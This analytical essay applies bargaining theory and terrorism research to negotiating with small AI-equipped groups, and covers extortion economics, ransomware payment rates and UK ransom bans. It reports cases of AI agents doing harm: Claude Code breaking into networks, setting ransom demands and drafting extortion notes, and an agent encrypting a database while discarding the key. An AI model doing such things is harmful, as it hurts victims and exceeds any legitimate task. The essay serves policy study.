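Suppose the group has a 10% chance of winning, and that fighting would cost it 0.05 and the state 0.2. The group expects 0.05 from fighting. The state expects 0.7, so it would give up as much as 0.30 to avoid a fight. Both sides prefer any settlement that gives the group between 0.05 and 0.30, the bargaining range, to fighting. At 0.15, for example, the group gets three times what it expects from fighting, and the state keeps 0.85 instead of 0.7.

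A small group rarely wins by seizing something, so p is better understood here as the chance that continued violence will get the group what it wants. That chance was low for the groups Abrahms studied.

The range has a width of g + h, which is 0.25 in this example and does not depend on p. If AI raised the group's chance of winning to 30%, the range would run from 0.25 to 0.50. The state would have to offer more, but an agreement would still be possible. A more capable group is therefore not necessarily harder to bargain with, as long as both sides know how capable it is and expect its capability to stay the same.

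Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling. That seems reasonable for most governments, but a group of risk-takers might prefer a 10% chance of total victory to a guaranteed 15% of what is in dispute.

### Why the two sides may not agree

One obstacle is private information. Suppose the group has found flaws in a power grid's software and thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, while the government doesn't know about the flaws and still thinks the chance is 10%. The group will not accept less than 0.35, and the government will not give more than 0.30. The group could correct the government's estimate by describing the flaws, but the government would then repair them.

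Fearon finds the same difficulty in the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and the Japanese could not explain how they planned to win without making victory less likely. A group with a powerful AI model has a similar problem, because a group without one can easily make the same claims. Breaking into a system and leaving a harmless file would be more convincing, but it would give investigators evidence.

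Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubts that private information explains long conflicts, because after a few years of fighting each side knows roughly what the other can do. A government facing a new cell with a new AI model has no such experience, so private information could be a serious obstacle to an agreement.

A stake that nobody can divide, such as a throne or a holy site, may also prevent a deal. Fearon thinks this obstacle is rarer than it looks, because the sides can add money or concessions on other issues, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses reportedly did to allocate building contracts. In the example, a draw that gave the group a 15% chance of the whole stake would suit both sides better than fighting. But a group that lost the draw could still expect 0.05 from fighting, so it might fight anyway. Powell concludes that the real difficulty with indivisible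 stakes is getting the loser to accept the result.

That is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. Fearon traces the problem between states to the lack of any authority that could enforce their agreements. A government that bargains with a gang on its own territory is slightly better off because its courts can hold the government to a promise of a shorter sentence, though no court can make a hidden group keep its word.

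### When the group expects better AI

The commitment problem becomes worse if the group expects to grow stronger. Suppose that the stake is worth 1 in each of two years, that whoever wins a fight this year keeps it for both, and that the other numbers are unchanged. If they fight now, the state expects 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6 and the group expects 2 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.15. Both would prefer an agreement that gave the group 0.15 in each year, which would be worth 1.7 to the state and 0.3 to the group.

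Suppose both sides expect better AI models to raise the group's chance of winning to 50% next year. Fighting would then be worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 to the group, so it would no longer settle for 0.15. Even if the group took nothing this year and only 0.45 next year, the state would end up with 1 + 0.55 = 1.55. Fighting now is worth 1.6 to the state, so it fights. The group would gladly promise to ask for only 0.15 next year, but the state has no reason to believe that promise.

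A smaller improvement can also make the agreement fail. If the group bargains hard enough next year to get everything the state would give up to avoid a fight, the agreement fails once the group's chance of winning exceeds 20%.

Fighting a small group mostly means finding and arresting its members. A government that knows where they are therefore has a strong reason to raid them before the next AI model comes out. The members also have a strong reason not to open talks, which might reveal their location. If the government cannot find them, it may later have to bargain with a stronger group.

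According to Powell, agreements break down because of large and rapid changes in power. Political talks often take years, while AI models can improve substantially within months.

Fearon points to a remedy in which the side that is growing stronger gives away some of the sources of its new strength, as European states did when they let rivals gain territory to match their own gains. A group can try something similar by giving up hardware. But much of its future strength may come from models that other people publish, and it cannot give those up in advance because anyone will be able to download them.

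A group may also expect to become weaker. If it has found flaws in a power grid, it knows that the government may repair them soon, which gives it a reason to attack before then. Disarming also weakens a group, which then has to trust the government. In 1985, during peace talks in Colombia, the guerrilla movement FARC helped to found a political party, the Patriotic Union. Over the following years, paramilitaries and members of the security forces killed thousands of the party's members, which gave the FARC good reason to keep its weapons.

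Powell adds that even if no one breaks a promise, a state may choose to fight because guarding against a group for years can be worse for it than fighting. Suppose the stake is worth 1, and the state loses 0.04 a year guarding against a group that keeps its capability, or 0.4 over ten years. If it fought, it would lose 0.2 and have a 10% chance of losing the stake as well, for an expected loss of 0.3, so it would rather try to eliminate the group.

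### How past groups ended

Cronin (2010) studied 457 groups that had carried out repeated attacks on civilians for political ends. Only about 18% of them had ever negotiated over their main aims. About one in ten of these negotiations clearly failed, but very few groups got what they wanted. Usually the talks stopped and started for years until the group disappeared for other reasons. About half of the groups that negotiated kept attacking during the talks, typically less often or less severely.

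Cronin concludes that talks rarely end a campaign by themselves but can help make the violence more manageable while other pressures take effect. She also finds that once a group has survived for five or six years, it is not clear that refusing to negotiate shortens its campaign or that negotiating prolongs it.

Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, listed 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006 and recorded the main reason for the end of each group that had ended. According to RAND's summary of the study, 268 of the groups had ended by 2006, 136 had splintered and 244 were still active. The table covers the 268 that ended, with group counts calculated from the percentages.

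| Main reason for the end | Share | Approximate number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the political process | 43% | 115 |
| Police and intelligence work | 40% | 107 |
| Victory | 10% | 27 |
| Military force | 7% | 19 |

The 43% excludes groups that splintered or were still fighting, so it does not conflict with Cronin's 18%. About 18% of all 648 groups ended through politics, but this matches Cronin's figure only by coincidence, because she counted groups that negotiated, whether or not they stopped fighting. The two studies are also not independent, because both used records kept by the same institute in Oklahoma City.

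These figures do not show how likely talks are to work with a newly discovered cell, because the groups that negotiated had lasted 20 to 25 years on average, compared with five to nine years for all of Cronin's groups. Talking may not have helped them survive, since groups that police break up early cannot negotiate later. Nearly all the groups that negotiated in recent decades also wanted control of territory, which the two sides can divide. RAND likewise found that groups with narrower goals were more likely to settle.

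The groups most relevant to frontier AI may be missing from these studies. Cronin left out groups that did not attack repeatedly, so a cell that made one devastating attack would not count. The database that Jones and Libicki used did not track attacks within a single country until 1998, according to RAND's full study, so it probably missed many small local groups. Among the groups it did include, those with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, while those with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. Whether AI would change that is unknown, because both studies ended long before small groups had access to it.

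### What talks need

A government needs to find someone who can speak for the group. A strong leader can persuade members to accept a compromise they would reject from anyone else, and Cronin finds that talks often become harder after a change of leader. She also finds that arresting leaders has helped end campaigns more often than killing them has. An imprisoned leader may still be useful in talks. Abdullah Öcalan had been in a Turkish prison for 26 years when he called on the PKK to disarm in February 2025, and the group announced in May that it would dissolve.

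With an unknown group, the government also has to make sure it is talking to the right people. The IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, used agreed code words so that the authorities could recognize its bomb warnings. A group today could sign its messages with a cryptographic key. The signature would show that the messages came from someone who held the key, but not that this person could give the group's members orders.

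The leader must be able to control the members. Large political organizations have committees and commanders for this, though Cronin warns that most terrorist groups lack the lines of authority that states have. A cell of four may be easier to control because its members all know each other, but any member with a copy of the model and access to a computer can continue the violence alone.

The two sides also need a way to communicate. Early contacts often go through people whom both sides respect, such as clergy, or through intelligence officers and foreign governments. During the Reagan administration, Sweden's foreign minister, Sten Andersson, passed American messages to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. A group that fears a raid is unlikely to use a channel that could reveal its location. It might prefer anonymous messages, though the government would find these harder to trust.

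Some of a group's members will probably reject any agreement. The IRA, the Palestinian movement and the Basque group ETA all split over peace talks, and Cronin notes that small splinter groups are often more violent than the organizations they leave. She cites Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter's study of 14 peace agreements in civil wars between 1988 and 1998. When terrorist attacks accompanied the talks, the parties carried out only a quarter of the agreements, compared with 60% when there were no attacks.

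Attacks by splinter groups don't have to end the talks. In Northern Ireland, negotiators on all sides blamed the splinter groups for attacking the peace process, and public anger strengthened support for an agreement. Cronin therefore advises governments to decide before talks begin how they will respond to the next attack.

A split in an armed group is more dangerous when the group's strength comes from software. Dissidents who left the IRA had to take weapons from its stores or find new ones, and whatever they took left less for those who stayed. A dissident who leaves with a copy of the group's AI model has one just as capable as the group's. The government can then face two dangerous groups, only one of which is willing to negotiate.

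### Whether talking does more harm than good

The usual objection to talks is that they reward violence. Toros (2008) describes negotiating with terrorists as a taboo subject and lists several influential scholars who opposed it. One of them, Paul Wilkinson, considered it totally unacceptable to hold talks with the group that killed 58 tourists at Luxor, Egypt, in 1997. Duyvesteyn and Schuurman (2011) explain that talks can greatly improve a group's legitimacy and popular standing while damaging the government's. This is why many governments say they never negotiate with terrorists, even while they maintain secret contacts.

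In *Negotiating with Terrorists*, Neumann (2007) accepts that democracies often negotiate and asks how they can do so without setting a dangerous precedent or weakening their political systems. He thinks the best opportunity comes when a group has started to doubt the value of violence, even if it is not close to defeat. The group's leaders also need enough control to make an agreement hold. He would begin formal negotiations only after the group had declared a permanent end to violence, and he wants peaceful parties to have a part in any political settlement.

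Waiting for a permanent end to violence spares a government from bargaining while attacks continue, but it would rule out many of the talks that Cronin counted. Secret contacts can begin before the violence ends. Jonathan Powell, Britain's chief negotiator on Northern Ireland from 1997 to 2007, described such contacts in a book discussed by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. He argued that governments often start in secret because they fear public opinion and do not want to undermine moderates.

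*Negotiating with Terrorists* (2009), a guide from IIASA, a research institute in Austria, argues that terrorism is encouraged by how many of their demands terrorists achieve, rather than by a government talking to them. A government could therefore discuss safe surrender or the release of hostages without offering to change its policy. The same distinction matters in disputes over paying ransoms.

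The objection is stronger for small groups with AI than for older movements. The FARC had to recruit thousands of people and fight for decades before the Colombian state made peace with it. If four people could win political concessions by breaking into a power company, many others would be able to try. Public talks with such a group would be a particularly bad idea, but a private conversation about how its members could surrender would set much less of a precedent.

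### Giving up a model

Peace agreements usually require a group to give up its weapons. In September 2005, an independent commission led by the Canadian general John de Chastelain reported that the IRA had put all its arms beyond use. The commissioners had watched this with a Catholic priest and a Methodist minister, and had compared the quantities with estimates from the British and Irish security forces. In Colombia, United Nations observers collected nearly 9,000 weapons from the FARC in 2017, after a peace agreement in 2016.

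Neither process was perfect. Cronin reports that the IRA kept buying guns in Florida after the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, and a British government assessment in 2015 concluded that the IRA still had access to some weapons. Several former FARC commanders announced in 2019 that they were returning to war. Partial disarmament still limits a movement that fights with rifles, because one that surrenders 900 of its 1,000 rifles can arm only a tenth as many people. It does not limit a group that deletes nine of its ten copies of a model, because the group can run the remaining copy and make more.

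An inspector cannot prove that a group has kept no copy of a model's weights. Even the weights of a very large model fit on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors also have no estimate of the total number of copies to check against, because copying weights does not deplete anyone's stock. If the weights are open, the group can download them again, so surrendering them achieves almost nothing. Returning stolen weights would be more useful, especially if the thieves had not shared them.

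An agreement would therefore have to cover things outsiders can check. The table lists five, with the main ways a group could still cheat.

| What the group gives up or limits | How outsiders could check | How the group could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Inspect premises, then count and remove accelerators | Rent computers or run a smaller model on a laptop |
| Materials | Inspect workshops and laboratories and remove dangerous items | Hide some of them, or make attacks that need only software |
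| People | Have members identify themselves and report to police | Conceal a member whom nobody knows about |
| Conduct | Investigate attacks and watch for forbidden targets | Prepare in secret, or make an attack look like someone else's |
| Access to services | Have AI and cloud companies close or monitor named accounts | Open accounts under other names or run a model privately |

Which checks matter most depends on the attack that the government fears. Checks on materials suit weapons such as the Yemen cell's guided rocket, because a group with a perfect copy of the rocket's software would still need an engine. Checks on hardware matter most if the group wants to run hundreds of agents, since that takes a lot of equipment and electricity. For a cyberattack by one or two people, the government may have to rely mainly on knowing who they are and what they do.

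The simplest way to enforce a limit on violence is to check what the group does. If a gang promises not to attack hospitals, a hospital will usually notice an attack, though it may not know which gang was responsible. But the government learns of a violation only after the attack. That may be acceptable when the attack locks a computer network that staff can restore within days, but not when it uses a biological weapon.

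A cyber group can permanently give up some of its strength by telling software companies about flaws it has discovered. Once the company repairs a flaw, every copy of the group's method for exploiting it stops working against the repaired systems. The government can test whether the flaw was real, but it cannot tell whether the group has kept others back. Even so, each disclosure reduces what the group can do, much as handing over a rifle would.

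Allowing the group to keep using a hosted model might sometimes be safer than banning the group, because the provider could monitor former members' accounts and warn the authorities if they began planning attacks again. The former members would have to agree to the monitoring, and it would work only if they did not also run a model privately.

A group can also use a ceasefire to become stronger. ETA declared one in 1998 and ended it the following year, saying that it had wanted relief from government pressure so that it could rearm. A group waiting for better AI could benefit from a pause without buying anything, so inspectors would have no preparations to detect. A government could reduce this risk by making short-term agreements that both sides review whenever much better models appear, but frequent reviews would give opponents of the agreement more chances to wreck it.

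### Which groups could reach an agreement

A territorial insurgency is the type of group most like a state and the easiest to bargain with, and outsiders can count its weapons. AI would make an agreement harder mainly if the insurgency's technical unit refused to join the agreement, since a few specialists could leave and take the software with them.

A clandestine political cell may want something negotiable, such as the release of prisoners. But it has no territory to offer in exchange, and it may lose its main protection if it comes out of hiding. Talks are more promising if the cell belongs to a wider movement whose leaders can speak for it. If it doesn't, a government can realistically offer safe surrender and perhaps shorter prison sentences, and leave the political question to parties that don't use violence.

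Criminal gangs want money and freedom, which can both be granted in part, so a gang and a government can often find terms that both prefer to continued violence. In 2012, mediators helped El Salvador's two main gangs agree a truce, and the government moved their leaders to less strict prisons. Murders fell by roughly half, but the truce collapsed within about two years and murders rose to new highs. Those gangs had thousands of members and controlled neighbourhoods. A gang of eight hackers has less to offer and could leave the country with its profits, so prosecutors are more likely to bargain with its members one at a time.

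A lone attacker has full control over whether his side keeps an agreement, but the authorities usually don't know about him until he acts. By then, the only negotiation may be with police outside a building. If his family or a colleague reports him earlier, the authorities are more likely to offer treatment or supervision than political concessions.

Apocalyptic sects are the hardest case. Fearon's argument depends on both sides losing something by fighting, and he makes an exception for anyone who enjoys fighting for its own sake. In the example, suppose the group values the destruction itself at 0.4, after subtracting its losses from fighting. It expects 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 from fighting, while the state will give up no more than 0.30, so there is no bargaining range. The range disappears once this net value exceeds 0.2, the amount the state would lose by fighting, so a group that enjoys violence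 only a little might still accept an offer.

If a sect wants to kill everyone outside it, a state cannot satisfy it by offering more of something else, and cannot grant part of the destruction. Better information would not help either, because the two sides would only learn how far apart they are. Cronin sees no realistic chance of negotiating with al-Qaeda's central leadership, partly because its terms are not negotiable and it ignores the wishes of the people it claims to represent. But she thinks talks with some of its affiliates could work, because many of them care more about local disputes.

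Some groups may come to value violence over time. A Middle East Quarterly review of Cronin's book quotes her observation that a group's survival can become more important than its cause. Such a group may refuse an offer that meets most of its stated demands, because accepting would leave its members without a purpose or an income.

### Offers to individual members

Even when a government has nothing to offer a group, it may be able to bargain with individual members. A member who joined for friendship or money may not share the founder's wish for destruction, and one who does share it may change his mind. Each member also has his own bargaining range. If he thinks he has a 50% chance of spending 20 years in prison, his expected sentence is ten years, so he may accept a guaranteed three years if the authorities can protect him and he trusts them to keep their promise.

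Under laws passed in 1980 and 1982, Italy offered shorter sentences to members of the Red Brigades who cooperated with the authorities. The Red Brigades were a left-wing group that kidnapped and murdered politicians in the 1970s and 1980s. Patrizio Peci, a senior member whom police arrested in 1980, gave information that led to many more arrests. In 1981, the group kidnapped and murdered his brother Roberto. A government that makes such offers therefore has to protect members' families too, or others will be afraid to come forward.

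Even Aum Shinrikyo had members who could respond to an offer. Ikuo Hayashi, a doctor who released sarin on one of the Tokyo trains, confessed after his arrest and helped investigators. Prosecutors did not ask for the death penalty, and he received a life sentence. An offer made before the attack might have reached other members who had doubts.

Former members can tell investigators which models a group uses, where it runs them and who else has a copy. Most of what outsiders know about Boko Haram's AI units comes from people who left. A departure also hurts a small group more, since a cell of four loses a quarter of its members when one person leaves. But the government may have fewer people to approach, because AI can replace some of the helpers who might have accepted an offer.

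## Extortion by small groups

A small group can also start the bargaining itself, by threatening a state or company and making a demand. Like a government that makes threats, the group has to convince the victim that it can do the harm, that it will do so if the victim refuses, and that it will stop once it gets what it wants.

### Proving the threat

A group that threatens to attack a power grid cannot describe the flaws it has found without helping engineers repair them, but other threats are easier to prove. A group that has stolen a million files can send ten of them as proof and still threaten to publish the rest. A gang that has already locked a hospital's computers mainly has to prove that it can unlock them, and it may do so by unlocking a file or two for free. This helps explain why criminals earn more from ransomware and stolen data than from threats of attacks they have not begun.

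The victim must also believe that the group will carry out its threat. Publishing stolen files takes a gang almost no effort, and it shows future victims what happens to those who refuse. In 2020, a hacker who had stolen records from the Finnish psychotherapy company Vastaamo began publishing about 100 patients' files a day when the company did not pay. He then demanded €200 from individual patients.

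A threat to carry out a single devastating attack is less believable, because after the attack the group would have nothing left to bargain with and the police would search much harder for its members. Unless the group values destruction for its own sake, the victim may reasonably suspect a bluff.

The group could try to remove this doubt by committing itself in advance, for example with a program that publishes the files at a deadline unless a member stops it. This makes the threat more believable, but it makes the group's promise not to publish after payment less believable, because if police arrest the only member who can stop the program, it will publish the files even if the victim has paid.

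### When paying is worthwhile

Suppose there is a chance t that the threat is real, and that the attack would cause damage D. A victim that refuses expects to lose t·D. If it pays, it loses the demand, x, and also F, the cost of encouraging later demands. Payment has only a chance k of preventing the harm, so the victim still expects to lose t·(1 − k)·D. Paying is therefore worthwhile only if

t·k·D > x + F

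If the damage would be $100 million, t is 0.3 and k is 0.6, the left-hand side is $18 million. A victim that estimates F at $5 million should not pay more than $13 million.

Each of the group's difficulties affects one part of this calculation. If a sample of stolen files raises t from 0.3 to 0.9, the ceiling for x + F rises from $18 million to $54 million. If the victim then learns that the group has cheated others, k might fall to 0.1 and the ceiling to $9 million. A group that proves it has the files can therefore still earn little if the victim doubts that it will keep its promise.

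F is the hardest part to estimate. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) draws on cases handled by Coveware, a Veeam-owned company that advises victims and negotiates with extorters. In an earlier review of Coveware's cases, Veeam warned that criminals usually come back to the same victims. It also described a comparison that executives still raise in meetings. In 2023, ransomware gangs attacked two large casino companies within days of each other. One reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million during ten days of disruption. The comparison makes paying look cheap, but it leaves out F, and two cases cannot show that payment caused the difference. The gangs may have damaged the second company's systems more before it refused.

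### More threats, real and false

AI can help a single criminal threaten many victims at once. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organizations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, but did not lock any files. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

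Claude helped break into the networks and sort the stolen files. It then examined each victim's finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote notes that gave exact financial figures and deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. In an example note that Anthropic reconstructed, the sender offers a list of files and some samples as proof, and promises to destroy the data after payment. Claude also drew up alternative plans, such as selling the data or blackmailing the individuals named in it.

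The case suggests that AI makes extortion easier to attempt. It is weaker evidence that AI makes extortion profitable, because Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid. But an extorter who can read the victim's accounts can estimate D more accurately, and so set x just below the most the victim would pay. Before AI, one person would have struggled to do this for 17 organizations in a month.

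AI also makes it easier for a group to make threats it cannot carry out. Such threats were already a problem in 2016, when the internet company Cloudflare investigated emails from a group that called itself the Armada Collective and threatened to overwhelm companies' websites with traffic unless the companies paid. Some had paid, but Cloudflare could not find any that the group had attacked. The group also gave several companies the same payment address, so it could not have known which of them had paid.

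Suppose a company receives ten demands a year and three are real, so t is 0.3 before it examines any of them. The table shows how AI could change this, with the damage still at $100 million and k at 0.6.

| Demands received | Real | False | t | Ceiling for x + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3 | 7 | 0.30 | $18 million |
| AI makes two more groups capable | 5 | 7 | 0.42 | $25 million |
| AI adds 20 false demands | 3 | 27 | 0.10 | $6 million |
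| Both | 5 | 27 | 0.16 | $9 million |

In the last row, the company faces more real threats than before but has less reason to believe any given threat. Groups that can do the harm then have to offer better proof, and some may have to begin the attack to show they are serious. Nobody seems to have measured how many false demands AI has produced, so the numbers are only illustrative.

A claim to hold stolen data is harder to fake than a threat to attack, because the victim can compare a sample with its own records. Invented data will rarely pass this check. Data from an earlier theft may pass, so the victim also has to find out when the sample was taken and what else the sender has.

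### Why gangs try to keep their word

No court will enforce a gang's promise, so extortion involves a commitment problem. A gang that attacks many victims can partly solve it, because its past conduct affects what the next victim will pay. If demanding a second payment from a victim would gain the gang $2 million but damage its reputation and lose it $10 million in later ransoms, it does better by keeping its word.

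A gang's reputation gives it a reason to keep a promise only if others would find out that it had broken it. A company that buys a decryption key can test it on its files immediately, and other victims will soon hear if the gang's keys do not work. But a company that pays a gang to delete stolen data receives only a message saying that the data has been deleted, so the gang can keep a copy without harming its reputation as long as nobody finds out.

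LockBit, once the most active ransomware gang, kept data that victims had paid to have deleted. It rented its software to other criminals, known as affiliates, for a share of their ransoms. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recounts that many lawyers and security advisers recommended paying LockBit because they thought it had a strong financial reason to keep its promises. In February 2024, police from Britain, the United States and other countries seized the gang's servers in Operation Cronos and found the paying victims' data.

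The police used this discovery to attack the gang's reputation as well as its computers. They took over the website where LockBit had named its victims and published information about the gang there. In May, they named the man they believed to be its leader, Dmitry Khoroshev. Britain's National Crime Agency also reported that more than half of LockBit's 194 affiliates seemed never to have received a ransom. These disclosures gave potential victims less reason to trust LockBit and potential affiliates less reason to join it. If such news lowers a victim's k from 0.6 to 0.2, the ceiling in the original example falls from $18 million to $6 million.

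LockBit put up a new website within days, and other gangs competed for its affiliates. The police had badly damaged trust in LockBit but could not stop criminals from starting again under another name.

A gang that intends to delete stolen data may not be able to delete every copy. In June 2026, a new group called Icarus stole customer data from the software company Klue. According to Coveware, Klue paid to have the data deleted, but a separate criminal group turned out to have samples and the names of the affected companies. Veeam cautions that the full story is uncertain. Lone attackers and very small groups made up 17% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 13% in the first. These attackers usually have no track record that a victim can check.

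An AI agent can prevent its user from keeping a promise the user meant to keep. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described an extortion attack it called JADEPUFFER, in which an AI agent broke into a server, stole passwords and encrypted 1,342 configuration entries from a database. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* explains that the agent displayed the decryption key once and never saved or sent it. Paying could not have recovered the data, so k was zero.

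The agent may also have invented the payment address, which was a well-known example from technical documentation. In Hindustan Times' *World’s first agentic AI ransomware attack, and an unchartered territory*, Sysdig's Michael Clark says the operator may instead have controlled that address. Although Sysdig described the attack as the work of an AI agent, Clark says in ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* that a person set up the operation, found the initial credentials and chose the victim. Nobody outside Sysdig had confirmed the account, and the company sells protection against such attacks.

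If more agents make mistakes like this, victims will have less reason to pay anyone whose attack looks automated. Gangs would then have to supervise their agents to get paid, so AI would save them less labour.

### How many victims pay

The share of Coveware's clients who pay has fallen for years. It averaged 77% in 2019, 30% in 2024 and 24% in 2025, and reached a record low of 19% in the second quarter of 2026. When criminals had stolen data without locking it, 15% of clients paid. In 2025, Coveware argued that paying to keep stolen data private was of little or no use, according to SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining*.

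The operation against LockBit cannot explain the whole decline, which began well before it. The share of victims who paid rose from 28% in the first quarter of 2024 to 36% in the second, just after the police revealed that LockBit kept its victims' data. It fell in the next two quarters. Victims may have taken time to act on the news, but better backups, legal advice and experience of earlier attacks probably mattered too.

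Other sources give higher figures because they count different victims. Paubox's *Why 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay last year* quotes Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* uses estimates from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. Sophos (2026) repeated its survey of ransomware victims.

| Source | Victims counted | Share that paid |
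|---|---|---|
| Veeam | Coveware's clients, second quarter of 2026 | 19% |
| Computing, from Chainalysis | Ransomware victims in 2025 | 28.8% |
| Paubox, from Verizon | Organizations in Verizon's report, 2025 | 31% |
| Sophos | Survey respondents whose data was encrypted | 48% |

Coveware's clients have specialist advice, so they may be more willing to refuse than most victims. Sophos's figure leaves out organizations that stopped the attack before the gang could lock their data, and these had less reason to pay. The Chainalysis estimate fell from 63.8% in 2024 to 28.8% in 2025, while the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by half. If some of those claims were false or exaggerated, part of the fall would reflect gangs bluffing more rather than victims refusing more often.

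Ransomware is still profitable, even though victims are making fewer payments. Computing reports that total revenue hardly changed in 2025, because the median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000. Among Coveware's clients, the median payment in the second quarter of 2026 was only $150,000, but a few very large payments raised the average to $1.88 million. Most of these came from law firms from which a gang called Silent Ransom had stolen confidential files. A law firm that expects $100 million of damage if its files are published might pay $5 million even if it thinks there is only a 10% chance that the gang will keep its word.

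### Whether never to concede

A victim deciding alone counts only the later demands it expects to face itself. Suppose a company with an F of $3 million and a ceiling of $18 million pays a gang $10 million. This looks like a good decision for the company, but if the gang spends the money on attacks that cost other companies $30 million, the payment does more harm than good overall. This is the main argument for banning all concessions.

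Governments have long claimed to follow such a rule with terrorist kidnappers. In *To Bargain or Not to Bargain* (1988), the economists Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler explained why the rule is hard to keep. If every potential kidnapper wants only a ransom and believes the government will never pay, nobody takes a hostage and the government never has to prove its resolve. But once someone has taken a hostage, it is too late to deter that kidnapping. The government has to weigh the harm of giving in against the hostage's life, and it may prefer to pay. Kidnappers who foresee this will look for a hostage valuable enough to make the government break its word.

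In 2011, for example, Israel released 1,027 prisoners in exchange for one captured soldier, Gilad Shalit. One of the prisoners was Yahya Sinwar, who later led Hamas in Gaza and helped plan the attack of October 7, 2023. A government that considered only Shalit's life could hardly have estimated the harm that might follow from the exchange.

In *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (2016), Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Sandler compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they conceded. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiations encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, and between 26% and 57% more from 1978 to 2013.

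Other researchers doubt that refusing to pay ransoms protects a country's own citizens. A 2017 study by New America, an American think tank, found that jihadist groups had freed 81% of their hostages from continental Europe, where several governments were believed to pay, but only 25% of their American hostages. It did not find that kidnappers took citizens of paying countries disproportionately often. Many kidnappers seize whichever foreigner they can reach and learn the person's nationality afterwards.

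Both findings could be true. If kidnappers choose victims without regard to nationality, ransoms encourage kidnapping in general, including of citizens whose countries refuse to pay. A country that refuses then bears most of the harm from its refusal but gets only a small part of the benefit.

A strict rule is also very demanding when lives are at stake. Suppose a gang has locked a hospital's systems and wants $2 million, the harm to patients would be equivalent to $100 million, and the gang's keys work 80% of the time. Since the threat is certainly real, paying is worthwhile unless F exceeds $78 million. A government could defend refusing only if it believed one payment would lead to a great deal of further harm, or if it could restore the hospital quickly another way.

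### Laws against paying

A legal ban on ransom payments can make a vow not to pay more believable, because an official who wanted to give in would have to break the law. In December 2026, the British government announced plans for such a ban in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). It would apply to public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and to operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. The government intends to include the ban in its National Security Bill, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the government gave no timetable.

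*UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the ban would also cover demands based only on stolen data, and that organizations that broke it could face fines. Medium and large organizations of all kinds would have to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours of discovering them and file a second report after 28 days.

The plan is weaker than an earlier version, which would have made victims outside the ban notify officials before paying so that the government could stop illegal payments (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). Companies outside the ban will now report a payment only after making it. They must still avoid paying anyone under British sanctions, because a breach is a criminal offence (OFSI, the office that enforces financial sanctions, 2023, *Ransomware and Sanctions*),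 but a victim often does not know who is behind a gang's alias.

To deter a gang, the ban has to change what the gang expects before it chooses a target. The government will tell infrastructure companies that the ban covers them, but it does not plan to publish the list. Suppose the ban covers a fifth of the companies a gang might attack, none of these pay, and a quarter of the others do. If the gang cannot tell them apart, it expects 20% of its victims to pay instead of 25%. The ban makes every company a slightly less attractive target but gives the covered ones no special protection. Schools and hospitals are easier to recognize, so the ban could protect them more if gangs choose their targets. Martin reports that experts have questioned whether they do, because many ransomware attacks are opportunistic.

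Gangs that choose their targets may move to companies the ban doesn't cover, as Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* predicts. They might also attack a few hospitals early on to test whether the government will stand firm. *Ransomware*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, warned that the proposals could do more harm than good to national security.

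The size of the ban's effect is also uncertain. In a Sophos survey, 72% of the state and local government bodies whose data was encrypted paid the ransom, which suggests that a ban could make a large difference. But James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT told Infosecurity Magazine that many British public bodies already have policies against paying.

Elsewhere, most governments have not banned ransom payments nationwide. North Carolina prohibited payments by its public bodies in 2021, and Florida did the same in 2022. Australia requires larger businesses to report ransom payments but does not forbid them. Dozens of governments have pledged that their central institutions will not pay, but the pledge does not bind companies.

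### Whether a small group could deter a state

A group with a very destructive capability might demand to be left alone instead of demanding money. It could threaten mass harm if a state acted against it, as nuclear powers threaten retaliation to deter attacks on themselves.

Armed groups have occasionally forced a state to change course in this way. In June 1995, Chechen fighters under Shamil Basayev seized a hospital in the Russian town of Budyonnovsk and held more than 1,000 hostages. Russia's assaults on the hospital failed, and it then agreed to a ceasefire and peace talks and let the fighters leave. That November, Basayev told journalists where to find radioactive caesium that his men had buried in a Moscow park. He had proved that he could obtain the material and bring it to the capital, but Russia made no comparable concession. In October 2002, about 40 attackers took more than 800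 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into the building and stormed it. At least 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas.

Basayev had a large insurgency behind him, whereas a group of a dozen people relies on secrecy for protection. To deter a state, the group has to reveal that it exists, which gives up some of that secrecy. Nuclear powers can deter each other because neither expects to destroy all of the other's weapons in a surprise attack, but police who find a cell in a single flat may be able to remove the whole threat in one night. Copies of a model that survived the raid would help the group retaliate only if a member remained free or an AI agent was already set up to act.

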